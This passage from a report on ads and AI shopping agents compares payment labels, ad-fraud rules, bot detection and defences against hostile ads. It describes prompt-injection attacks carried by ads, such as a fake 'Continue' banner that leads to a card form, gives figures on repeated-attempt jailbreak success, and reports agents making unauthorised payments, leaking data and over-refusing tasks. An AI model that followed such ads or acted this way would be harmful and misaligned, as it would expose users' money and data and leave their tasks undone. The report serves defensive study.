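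That wording doesn't fit tool servers well. A small server that returns its own affiliate links may not count as an online platform, and it presents nothing on a screen. The client has the interface, but it didn't choose the ad and usually lacks the information the article requires.

Another part of the same article comes closer to a solution. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* says very large platforms must let users declare their own posts as commercial and must show that declaration to other users. The platform controls what appears on the screen, but it relies on the user who knows about the payment to declare it. The same source reports that influencers frequently fail to disclose commercial content, so giving people a way to declare it doesn't guarantee that they will.

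### ChatGPT keeps its ads out of the answer

OpenAI avoids the problem for the ads it sells itself. A separate system chooses each ad, which appears with a label below ChatGPT's response. OpenAI began testing these ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. By August, ads had also launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

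The label doesn't depend on the model because the app displays it directly. By default, ChatGPT can't see the ad, but a user can share it with the model by choosing "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu. A separate OpenAI help page lists the advertiser's name as part of every ad, whereas only 30% of ads in the census named the advertiser. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an outside audit that also found that ChatGPT's ads were separate from the generated text.

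Keeping the ad from the model also improves security, because a hostile instruction in the ad can't influence the answer unless the user shares the ad with the model. But the model can't warn the user, unprompted, that the advertised boots are worse than the ones it just recommended.

OpenAI can keep its own ads separate from ChatGPT's answers because it controls both the ads and the screen. A tool server has no screen, so its output normally has to pass through the model to reach the user. If ChatGPT called a shopping server that returned sponsored listings for boots, OpenAI's separation would not apply to them.

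OpenAI is also testing more conversational ads. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026) describes "Sponsored Agents", which are run on behalf of a business and talk to users after they click an ad. Everything these agents write is advertising, but the user has chosen to enter the conversation through a labelled ad.

### A payment label that the client displays

Pouryousef and colleagues propose labeling ads in tool results with a separate label similar to ChatGPT's. The server would annotate each paid item to show that it is sponsored, who the advertiser is, why the server chose the item, what the commercial relationship is and where the link leads. The client would show these details directly to the user, regardless of what the model wrote.

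In the boots example, the client would read the annotation on the first pair and display "Sponsored" next to the recommendation. The user would see the label even if the model left it out of its sentence. If the agent tried to buy the boots without recommending them first, the client could show the label when it asked for permission to pay.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) could accommodate a payment annotation without much redesign. *mcp_types*, part of the reference for its software kit, describes annotations as optional information that a client can use to decide how to use or display something. The July 2026 revision also lets clients and servers announce support for optional extensions, so a few companies could try a payment annotation before it became part of the standard. The annotation would need to apply to each product separately, though, because one piece of content may list 20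 products, only two of which are paid placements.

The display could be awkward because the client has to work out which product the model is recommending, and a model may shorten a name or compare three products in one sentence. A simpler client could list every paid item from the search in a separate panel. But if the server returned five sponsored products and the model ignored them all, the panel would still show all five to the user.

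Client companies have some reason to support the label. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising that ads would not come to Claude, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called pay-to-rank advertising "catastrophic". Unlabelled ads in tool results would undermine both positions. A client company that sells its own ads has another reason, because it earns nothing from ads that arrive through someone else's server.

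Server owners have much less reason to cooperate, because agents in the earlier experiments tended to choose labelled products less often. Owners would have more reason if large clients or directories refused to list servers that hid their ads.

### Ad metadata that travels with a page

The second proposal is meant to preserve publishers' income. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) suggest that publishers offer each page in a new format for agents, the Agent Text Markup Language. The page would include structured data about an ad along with the article. The agent would pass that data to the client, which would show the ad to the user at a suitable point. The publisher would get paid when the ad reached a person.

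Both proposals rely on the client to display something that the model can't remove. The annotation labels a product already in the results, while the metadata adds an ad that the user would not otherwise have seen. The metadata also differs from TIME's agent-only ads, which give the advertiser's text to the model and let its output determine what the user is told.

Bandara and colleagues describe their advertising model as a preliminary sketch. Their sample page has fields for authorship, price and content, but none for an ad. They don't specify when in a conversation the ad should appear, or how a publisher would verify that the client had shown it. A client that reported its own ad views would have the same incentive problem as a publisher that counts its own clicks.

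Publishers would clearly benefit, because they otherwise earn no ad revenue when an agent reads and summarizes an article. The companies that make clients have little reason to agree. As Bandara and colleagues acknowledge, a publisher's ad would compete with whatever those companies themselves sell, and users would probably prefer an agent that showed no ads.

They suggest that publishers could share the revenue with the client company, or that regulators could require clients to carry the ads, as some broadcasting rules require television services to carry certain channels. Sharing revenue would take a separate agreement between each publisher and each client company. Compulsory ads would require regulators in many countries to agree on rules for a kind of product they have barely begun to regulate. The annotation seems much easier to start with, since one client and one server could use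 it even if no others did.

### What would stop false declarations

A dishonest server owner could hide a payment by leaving out the payment annotation, without stating anything false. MCP offers little protection against this. Its specification tells clients to treat a server's descriptions of its own tools as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and even the name a server gives itself is unverified, so a payment declaration would be no more reliable.

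Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that clients and directories compare the declarations with the links in the same result. A server that declares no ads but returns links with affiliate identifiers would fail this check. The check would catch many of the ads in the census, since 41.7% of the links had such an identifier. Redirects through the owner's address would be a weaker sign, because some sites use them only to count clicks.

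The check would miss products whose sellers paid directly for their position. About 1,780 of the links in the census led straight to a shop, and 1,353 of those had an affiliate identifier. The other 430 or so had none, so a dishonest owner could hide the payments behind those links by deleting the label or statement that had revealed them. Sellers who wanted to avoid disclosure could also switch from commissions to flat fees, which leave nothing in the link.

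Bandara and colleagues address a related problem, publishers who lie about how much a human supervised their content. They propose that each publisher digitally sign its declarations with a key tied to its identity. They admit that a signature proves only who made a statement, not that the statement is true, but a publisher caught lying repeatedly could lose its key and the trust of every agent that checks. The same method could cover payment declarations. It would probably work better on a large retailer or newspaper than on an anonymous developer, who could start again under a new name.

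A false destination is easier to detect than a hidden payment because the client can follow the link and see where it leads. But following the link may register as a click, so Pouryousef and colleagues opened none of the 6,499 links. A client that checked every link before showing it could send advertisers many visits that no person made.

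## Detecting and counting agents' ad views and clicks

When an agent clicks a paid link for boots, the seller may owe money for the click. Whether the seller should pay is unclear, because the visit is automated but the person who sent the agent may be about to buy the boots. Advertising rules have long treated automated visits as worthless, which was usually right when the visitors were crawlers and fraudsters' bots.

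### What the billing rules cover

In the ad industry, "invalid traffic" means views and clicks that advertisers shouldn't pay for. *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic* (Bjorke, 2025) gives Google's definition as ad activity that doesn't come from "a real person with genuine interest". An agent shopping for its user isn't a real person, but its clicks may reflect genuine interest. Google's *About invalid traffic* defines the term by genuine interest alone, but its first example is clicks and views from bots and automated software. Google's *Invalid clicks* groups automated tools with "other deceptive software". Google's rules don't mention software that clicks for someone who wants to buy.

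The Media Rating Council, which audits ad measurement in the United States, sets the standard for accredited companies in its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020). The addendum divides invalid traffic into two categories. Companies must remove "general" invalid traffic, such as known crawlers, which they can find with lists and simple checks. "Sophisticated" invalid traffic, such as traffic from custom automation software or crawlers that pose as people, takes more analysis to find, and looking for it is optional.

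An agent could fall into either category or neither, depending partly on where it runs. The standard calls for companies to filter visits from data centres that are a consistent source of invalid traffic, but exempts legitimate browsing on a virtual machine (a simulated computer that someone uses remotely). An agent running in the cloud for a real user might qualify for that exemption. The data-centre rule wouldn't apply to an agent running on the user's own laptop.

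The check against the shared list of bots is also easy to pass. IAB (2016), an advertising trade body, explains that a visitor's User-Agent string must match a list of known browsers and not a list of known bots. Amazon alleges that Comet sends the same string as Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). If so, Comet would pass both checks.

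The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026), published in July, lists "human-involved" exposure to ads through agents as a grey area. The council plans to finish new AI standards in early 2027. The trade body's technical arm, IAB Tech Lab, has also drafted guidance on bots, but MediaPost's *IAB Opens AI Bot Guidance For New Web Rules* describes it as help for publishers deciding which bots to admit, which is a separate question from billing.

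The existing standard leaves some room for a new category because "valid" has never strictly meant "human". The Media Rating Council's *Human Labeling of Metrics Filtered for Invalid Traffic* (2017) bars companies from labelling filtered traffic as human, since filtering can't guarantee that it is. The council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that it also avoids the word "fraud" because it can't always tell what someone intended. Zagorski argues in *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human* that the industry needs a new term for trusted agents. That may be right, but Zagorski's company, DoubleVerify, sells ad verification and would have a new kind of traffic to verify.

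Google may suspend a publisher whose site has a lot of invalid traffic, so frequent visits from agents could get a publisher suspended even if it has done nothing wrong.

### Telling agents from people

For *FP-Agent*, Wang and colleagues built a website that recorded what each visitor's browser reported about itself and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Seven agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Each agent completed about 1,000 sessions, and the students completed 546 in total. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. They then trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third.

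The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of each group that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Information used | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser details | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93–0.97 |

The clearest sign of an agent was its pointer, which jumped straight to whatever it clicked, while the students' pointers left a continuous trail. Atlas, ChatGPT Agent and Comet also pasted their text instead of typing it, and the agents that did type pressed keys much faster and more evenly than people.

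The browser details were less informative than the combined scores suggest. They mostly identified the computer, and Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome looked identical on the same Mac. The students used their own computers, so the classifier could partly separate them from the agents by recognizing the laboratory's machines. That may also be why adding browser details helped so much on unfamiliar tasks, but they would help less with agents running on their users' own laptops.

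Perfect accuracy in this test also doesn't rule out a troublesome number of false alarms. The test set contained only about 109 human sessions, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of human sessions could make no mistakes on so few. If agents made 1% of all ad clicks, a classifier with that error rate would flag about twice as many human clicks as agent clicks.

With both kinds of information, accuracy levelled off after about a minute of browsing, and an ad click may come sooner. The delay matters little for billing because companies can remove clicks later. PPC Land's *Invalid traffic* reports that they have 14 days after a campaign ends to make the more sophisticated corrections. A bigger obstacle is that an ad in a frame from another origin can track the pointer only inside that frame, so the ad company would need the publisher's help to track it on the rest of the page.

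The one agent that Cloudflare caught was Manus, which is on Cloudflare's register of verified bots and had probably identified itself.

### Signals that come from the tools

Many of these signals are side effects of how developers built the agents. Claude for Chrome normally fills in text fields without pressing any keys, but switched to keystrokes when the forum task's prompt asked for them. The delays between Browser Use's and Skyvern's keystrokes are set in their source code. Skyvern already reports a screen size and time zone that don't match the computer it runs on. Wang and colleagues found no sign that current agents try to evade detection, and they expect an arms race if that changes.

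*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, July 2026), a second study, suggests that some signals are harder to remove. The researchers trained four detectors to sort visitors into people and bots, then gave them 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome. Two neural networks mistook 39.1% and 34.5% of these sessions for people, and a third detector mistook 30.0%. The fourth mistook none, though the researchers consider this a brittle coincidence. When they added "agent" as a third category, the three types of model they tested identified every agent session in all 30 runs.

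The researchers then disguised some sessions with artificial mouse movements or replayed movements from real people. The models still detected every agent. The agent ran Chrome through Playwright, a common library for controlling browsers from code, which doesn't produce the stream of small signals that a physical mouse sends, even when the movements copy a person's path across the screen.

The model caught every agent using only two measurements, how often mouse events occurred and how often the pointer jumped straight to a click, and 99.4% of its "agent" labels were correct. When it used only the straightness of the pointer's path, it also caught every agent, but only because it labelled every visitor an agent.

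These results probably overstate how easy detection would be on a real site. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, while the agent searched Google, read Wikipedia and filled in forms, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. *FP-Agent* gave people and agents the same tasks, so its similar finding about pointers is stronger evidence.

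Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their detector recognizes browser automation rather than AI. A Playwright script could leave the same trace, and an agent that moved the pointer through the operating system might not. Neither study examined whether anyone wanted to buy something. A fraudster using Browser Use to click ads and a shopper using it to compare boots could look the same.

### What a signed request proves

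Websites would have to guess less if agents could prove who runs them. Web Bot Auth, an emerging scheme that several bot-detection companies support, lets agents do this with cryptographic signatures. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs part of its request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the sender had access to the secret key and that nobody altered the signed part in transit. Akamai, which sells bot protection, also lists Know Your Agent and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol among the new schemes.

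The signature doesn't show that a user wanted the click. If a hostile ad tricks a signed agent into clicking, the click still has a valid signature. Forrester's *Secure The Future Of Internet Traffic As Agents Take Over* warns that attackers can hijack previously trustworthy agents. A publisher could also ask an ordinary signed agent to visit its site and click the ads.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should declare their purpose and who authorized them, and that websites should disclose how they treat agents. Knowing that an agent is shopping for boots would be more useful to an ad platform than knowing which company runs it. But an agent can easily sign a false declaration of purpose, so what it does after the click, especially whether it buys, is better evidence of interest.

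Signing is also voluntary. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that don't take part, and those that do can choose when to sign. Since many websites refuse visitors that identify themselves as AI, an agent may lose access by signing.

### Amazon's complaint about Comet

In its November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, Amazon argued that agents such as Comet's generate ad traffic and that Amazon's engineers must "detect and filter out these non-human impressions" before the company bills advertisers, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. This allegation concerns Amazon's costs and includes no count of the ads Comet viewed or clicked.

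Courts have so far based their rulings on other issues. In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred Comet's agent from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. Amazon relied on an anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires a loss of at least $5,000. PPC Land reports that the judge based the finding of loss on the hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to block and detect Comet, without mentioning ad traffic.

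On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban. It held that, on the facts presented, the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The case then returned to the lower court, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

The ruling concerns the meaning of "access" in an anti-hacking law, so Perplexity would be stretching it to argue that the user also views the ads. The court also limited its decision to the record before it, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*. An ad platform could accept that the user is the one visiting and still decline to charge for an ad that no person saw.

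### What the published figures count

There seems to be no independent count of how many ads agents view or click for real users, or how often those clicks lead to purchases. Most available figures come from companies that sell bot protection, and those figures measure other things.

Wang and colleagues cite Cloudflare's estimate that AI bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025, but that includes crawlers collecting training data. ClickFortify, which sells click-fraud protection, repeats a figure from HUMAN Security, another vendor, that agents made up about 1.7% of AI traffic in late 2025. Writing for HUMAN Security in *Seeing Beyond the Headlines*, Azad and Waters (2026) attribute most past automated ad clicks to known crawlers and programs that scan ads for problems. If these claims are right, agents still made only a small share of automated ad clicks at the time, though their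 use may have grown a good deal since.

Overall rates of invalid traffic vary too much to be conclusive. PPC Land reports that DoubleVerify found violations on 0.6% of the North American ad traffic it measured, while another vendor, Lunio, classed 17.62% of LinkedIn traffic as invalid. The rates differ partly because some vendors count views on campaigns they already protect and others count clicks. Both results also suit the companies' marketing, since a low rate suggests that protection works and a high one suggests that advertisers need it. Neither rate separates out agents working for real buyers.

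A large shop could produce much better evidence by matching ad clicks from agents that sign their requests to orders and returns, though this method would still miss agents that don't sign.

### When an agent's click is worth paying for

Suppose an advertiser pays $1 per click and 2% of people who click go on to buy. Each sale then costs $50 in advertising. If agents make a share *s* of the clicks, people buy at rate *h* and agents buy at rate *a*, the average cost per sale at a price *c* per click is:

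Cost per sale = *c* / [(1 − *s*)*h* + *sa*]

The table shows the result when the advertiser pays for every click. All the numbers are invented.

| Share of clicks from agents | No agents buy | 1% of agents buy | 2% buy | 6% buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $55.56 | $52.63 | $50.00 | $41.67 |
| 30% | $71.43 | $58.82 | $50.00 | $31.25 |
| 50% | $100.00 | $66.67 | $50.00 | $25.00 |

Agents raise the average cost when they buy less often than people and lower it when they buy more often. In the laboratory, most clicks on the hotel banner led to a booking, but those agents had been told to find or book a hotel. Agents that only compare prices might almost never buy.

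Agents' clicks can be profitable even when they raise an advertiser's average cost per sale. If the advertiser earns $80 on each sale before advertising costs, $1 clicks cover their cost when at least 1.25% of them lead to a sale. Agents that buy after 1.5% of their clicks would raise the average, but each of their sales would cost about $67 in clicks, less than the $80 it earns.

This assumes that the agent would not have bought without the click, but Claude sometimes chose the advertised hotel without clicking its banner. If half of the agents' purchases would have happened anyway, the break-even rate doubles to 2.5%. Returned purchases shouldn't count either.

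Filtering out every agent click can also mislead the advertiser. Suppose an advertiser gets 10,000 clicks at $1 each, 3,000 of them from agents. People buy 140 pairs of boots, and agents buy 180, a sale for 6% of their clicks. If the ad platform removes all the agent clicks, the advertiser pays $7,000 instead of $10,000, so each of the 320 sales really costs about $22.

The advertiser's report might not include all of these sales, because the council's standard forbids companies from crediting sales to invalid traffic, and Google removes invalid conversions from its reports along with the clicks. The advertiser would then see 140 sales at $50 each and might cut its budget, although the ads were bringing in more than twice as many. The publisher would earn nothing from the clicks that produced more than half of the actual sales.

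## Defences and how far tests support them

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy waterproof boots for under $120 from a particular shop. The shop's page has a banner with the words "Confirm your delivery details to see prices" and a "Continue" button. The button opens the attacker's page, which has a form for an address and a card number. To get the card number, the attacker must get past the ad platform's review, any ad blocker, the model's resistance, the limits on the agent's actions and, finally, the user. Researchers have tested some of these defences far more thoroughly than others.

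### Review before the ad runs

Google reviews both the ad and the page it leads to, and a banner made to look like a notice from the shop would probably break its rules on misleading ads. A human reviewer would have a good chance of noticing the problem, but software does much of the reviewing. The attacker could also show the reviewer a harmless page and show the form only to visiting agents, as with the cloaked site described earlier.

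It is unclear whether any large ad platform has a rule about text aimed at AI systems. Such a rule would cover an ad that tells agents to ignore their instructions, or the hidden "APPROVED" text in the military-glasses scam. It would do little about the boots banner, which never mentions AI and could be addressed to a person. A stricter rule against all hidden text would also reject ads with honest descriptions for screen readers.

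Rejecting a hostile ad does not reduce the number of tasks the agent completes for the user, because the agent never encounters the ad. But nobody has measured how many hostile ads get past this screening.

### Removing the ad from the page

Ad blockers work from filter lists. Some rules stop the browser from requesting anything from known advertising addresses, and others hide parts of the page that match a pattern, such as a class name typical of banners. If the boots banner comes from a listed address, the browser never loads it, so the agent can't follow instructions in it, rely on its claims or trigger a charge by clicking it. Comet and one version of Browser Use already come with an ad blocker.

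The hiding rules are less reliable for agents than for people because they usually change only how the page looks and leave the ad's text in the DOM. In the University of Washington tests, Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome read hidden elements on the main page, so either might still read an ad hidden from its user.

Lists also miss ads that nobody has added yet, and a shop's own sponsored listings can come from the same address as its ordinary products. In the census of tool servers, a widely used list matched fewer than one in 20 paid links.

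Hiding third-party frames, as Google has designed Chrome's agent to do, needs no filter list but leaves ads outside frames visible. On one real page that Iqbal examined in a crawl, an advertiser's script had written a "Buy Now" button directly into the site's own document. A filter rule that blocked the script would have removed the button. Across the crawl, the browser's standard records missed 75.6% of the third-party elements that can take a visitor to another page.

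The site's owner or a language model can also label the untrusted regions of a page so that the agent can mask them. This defence depends heavily on accurate labels. Iqbal cites a test of one such system in which a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a prompt-based defence.

Blocking ads can also hide information the user needs. On the Austrian news site, some of the discount codes that users asked for appeared only in ads, so an agent with a perfect blocker would have failed those tasks. Hiding every sponsored listing in a shop would sometimes hide the best product. A sensible default might be to block ads unless the user asks for deals, though this would leave bargain hunters the most exposed to hostile ads. There seems to be no published test of how many hostile ads a filter list keeps from an agent, or how many tasks it makes the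 agent fail.

### Training the model to resist

If the banner reaches the model, the next defence is the model's training. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write injections, then trains its models to resist them while still finishing legitimate tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own tests, up from 96.23%.

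That still leaves about one success in 480 attempts, and ads are a cheap way to make many attempts. If 100,000 agents loaded a hostile ad that succeeded as often as OpenAI's automated attacker, the attack would work about 210 times.

The security company Gray Swan runs an outside benchmark that gives the attacker up to 15 attempts at each scenario. The table combines OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

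| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Each company reported results for its own models, and the sets of attacks may have differed, so comparisons between one company's models are more reliable than comparisons between companies. OpenAI's result combines coding, tool use and computer use, so it is not a rate for web browsing alone. The attackers' goals included stealing data and making unauthorised payments.

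According to The Decoder, Anthropic's separate browser tests of Opus 5 found no successful attacks across 129 scenarios. This is an excellent result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, a true success rate of just over 2% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. Attackers also keep using whatever works instead of choosing at random.

None of these models is its company's newest. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A review of two later Anthropic models, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports further improvement in resisting indirect injection.

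Repeated attempts can greatly increase an attack's chance of success. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

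If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 16 attempts would have been enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. The actual rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, which suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks but was easy to fool with others. An advertiser needs to find only one attack that easily fools the model.

These tests measure resistance to hostile instructions, but the boots banner is closer to a lie. The agent fails by accepting that the shop needs the delivery details before it will show prices, not by following an order to abandon its task. A model that scores well against injections could still make this mistake, just as GPT-5.2 resisted injected instructions but often accepted forged data. Iqbal quotes OpenAI's concession that even the problem of hostile instructions is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

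Resisting attacks can also reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never carried out the attacker's goal in the hostile-ad experiment, but in a different test its caution left most of its users' tasks unfinished.

### Detectors that read the page first

A company can also run a separate program that checks each page for injections before the page reaches the agent's model. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 500 pages with injected text and 500 clean ones, divided equally among X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the five sites.

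| Detector | Hostile pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0–1% | 6–44% |
| WARD | 0–2% | 26–47% |
| PromptArmor | 0–18% | 12–44% |
| BrowseSafe | 41–64% | 7–39% |
| DataSentinel | 27–100% | 0–85% |

WebSentinel missed almost no hostile pages but flagged 26% of clean pages on average. If an agent with this detector opened 1,000 pages, ten of them hostile, the detector would flag all ten and about 260 harmless pages. An agent that left every flagged page would abandon more than a quarter of the pages it opened, and one that asked its user about each flagged page would interrupt them about 270 times.

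The clean pages came from real sites but most of the hostile ones were synthetic, so error rates on a real shop could be quite different. The detectors also look for injected commands, which the boots banner doesn't contain.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

The remaining technical defences assume that ads will sometimes fool the model. Vardanyan argues that even a 1% failure rate is too high for an agent with access to a user's bank and email, and that code, rather than the model's judgement, should limit what the agent can do. Researchers have built at least three such systems, which check the agent at different points: when it types, when the browser sends a request, and when the model chooses an element.

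SOPGuard, from Wang and colleagues, checks what the agent types. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin. If the model summarises that data or calculates something from it, the result keeps the label, and text drawn from two sites gets both labels. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, it stops the agent and asks the user.

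To test SOPGuard, the researchers had agents handle private data on one site and then visit a second site with hostile text. Without SOPGuard, Atlas wrote the private data into the second site in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92. The researchers could add SOPGuard only to the open-source BrowserOS, where it reduced such transfers to zero.

With the defence, tasks took 2 to 6% longer. There was no significant drop in completed tasks, although even without the defence BrowserOS completed only 16 to 53% of the tasks in three standard benchmarks.

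SOPGuard would not stop the agent from clicking "Continue", because it doesn't check clicks. On the attacker's page, it would intervene if the agent tried to type in an address it had read in the user's shop account. But SOPGuard only labels data that comes from an earlier page. If the user had put the address and card number in the request, as the researchers did in the sweepstake experiment, SOPGuard's rule would let the agent type them into the form.

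In the threat model Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker either owns the page that receives the data or posts text on it. This covers the page an ad banner links to, but not a banner in a third-party frame.

Another weakness is that the model decides which earlier data a new piece of text came from, so a hostile page can try to mislead it about the text's origin. Handwritten attempts made almost no difference, and automatically optimised ones raised the rate of leaks slightly.

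### Permission for each kind of request

Chrome's agent sorts websites into those it may read and those it may also act on. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, consider this too coarse. On a shopping site, for example, an agent with permission to act could empty the basket or place ten orders. Their system instead gives permission for particular actions.

This defence relies on clicks with consequences ending up as requests from the browser to a website. A request to a shop's order address identifies the action as placing an order, which the click's position on the screen does not. The website publishes an agent sitemap, a list that matches its requests to named actions. A language model then reads the user's task, without seeing any web page, and selects the sites and actions that the task needs. The user approves the selection, and a browser extension blocks everything else.

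For the boot purchase, the permissions might cover viewing products, changing the basket and placing an order of up to $120. The "Continue" button would send the browser to a site that isn't on the list, so the extension would block the request and the agent would never see the form.

That follows from the design, but Meng and colleagues didn't test it with an ad. Their threat model covers hostile text on trusted sites, for example in a product review, and hostile sites that the user sends the agent to by mistake, but third-party ad frames aren't mentioned. Their sample policy for Amazon allows requests to Amazon's ad server, so the ads would load and the model would read them.

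In the main security test, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for storing code. The permissions allowed only reading and writing issues, and every script tried to do something else, such as steal access keys or delete projects. The extension blocked all 12. This is good evidence that the blocking works, but the test didn't measure how much harm an attacker could do with the permitted actions.

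Pages took 7 to 15% longer to load, depending on the size of the sitemap. The researchers did not measure how many tasks agents completed. A missing permission would leave an agent stuck, however, and some of their other results suggest how much this might affect completion. Three models from 2025 chose the right permissions for 94 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. In 32 cases where a shopping task also needed a value, such as a maximum price, the models got both the permissions and the value right 81 to 97% of the time.

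The system also gives no permissions for a request that names no shop, such as "purchase a coffee maker", so users can't ask an agent to compare shops of its own choosing. Someone has to write the sitemaps and update each one when its website changes. Meng and colleagues wrote one for GitLab by hand, with 51 entries.

### One element at a time

Iqbal's INTACT is the only one of the three systems that explicitly includes third-party ads in its threat model, whether they are in a frame or in the site's own document. It records which script created or changed each element on the page and what actions the element allows (opening a page for a link, none for plain text).

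The model then processes one element at a time. Its input is the user's task, that element and a list of the actions chosen so far, without the text of any other element. If it chooses to click, the click can only apply to that element. Ad text that tells the agent to press the shop's checkout button has no effect, because the model processes the ad and the button separately. INTACT asks the user before the agent acts on any third-party element.

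Iqbal built a small example that resembles an advertising dispute. A user asks an agent to open Insurer A's quote on a comparison site that shows quotes from four insurers, but promotional text supplied through Insurer B's partner programme includes a request for AI assistants to open B's instead. An ordinary agent opened B's quote, and INTACT opened A's.

The larger test used saved copies of 1,091 real pages, each with one added attack. Iqbal told the model, GPT-6 Luna, to follow any injected instruction, to find out what an agent that obeyed every attack could still do. With an ordinary planner that read the whole page, 73.1% of the attacks succeeded. With INTACT, 12.8% reached a request for the user's consent, and none could go further without it.

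Attacks reached the user most often when the hostile text asked the agent to use the attacker's own form field. About 5% of these attacks reached the user from a frame and 44% from the site's own document. In most of those cases, the planner proposed clicking a "Continue" button that the attacker had added. A planner that sees only that button can easily mistake it for part of the form it is filling in. When the text asked the agent to act on some other element, only 1.5% of attacks reached the user.

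The boots banner has the same kind of button, so INTACT might well ask the user about it. If the user approved, the agent would open the attacker's page. The attacker would own that site, and INTACT treats site owners as trusted. Iqbal's threat model excludes attacks that span several pages. It also excludes ads whose scripts run directly in the shop's page, because such scripts can press the shop's buttons without an agent's help.

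INTACT increases the median planning time from 2.5 to 83 seconds per task, though Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5. In 3.7% of tasks, a judge model rated the ordinary planner's plan suitable and INTACT's unsuitable. No agent carried out the plans, so the real loss could be larger or smaller. It may be larger for shopping than for most tasks, because a planner that sees one element at a time can't compare the prices of two products.

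### Asking the user

SOPGuard and INTACT leave difficult cases to the user. Many commercial agents do something similar, as Operator did. OpenAI now gives its agents a confirmation policy that specifies when they should get approval, for example before buying something or sending certain messages.

OpenAI tested the policy in realistic workplace applications, with deliberately ambiguous instructions. With the policy, the share of relevant tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, it fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy made no real difference to how often Astra leaked data (4.3% without it, 4.5% with it).

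The remaining failures probably occur because the policy is an instruction to the model, so it works only when the model recognises that it is about to do something that needs approval. SOPGuard and INTACT use code to request approval, which would interrupt the agent even if it saw no need to ask.

A confirmation step also depends on the user reading the prompt. None of the tests of the three research systems showed the prompts to real users, so they did not measure how often people would approve a request. SOPGuard's result of zero means only that no data crossed between sites without a request for approval.

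INTACT would have interrupted the user on 112 of the 1,091 tasks even when there was no attack. In 58 of these, the agent was answering a cookie notice or similar dialog. In another 22, INTACT wrongly treated a second address owned by the site as a third party, as with Sam's Club and samsclubimages.com. The other 32 involved services such as video players and calendars.

If a hostile ad triggered a prompt in one task out of 1,000, the user would see about 100 harmless prompts for each dangerous one. Most people would probably get used to pressing "Approve".

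Clearer wording could help users judge permission requests. When Claude for Chrome requested permission to click on a shop's site, it did not identify the button, so the user had no basis for a decision. SOPGuard's prompt shows which site the data came from and where it is going, so the user of the boots agent would at least learn that an unfamiliar address was about to receive their details. CELLMATE requests approval only once, before the agent starts, which is less tiring, but the user has to approve the permissions without knowing what the agent will find.

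### A bad purchase from the right shop

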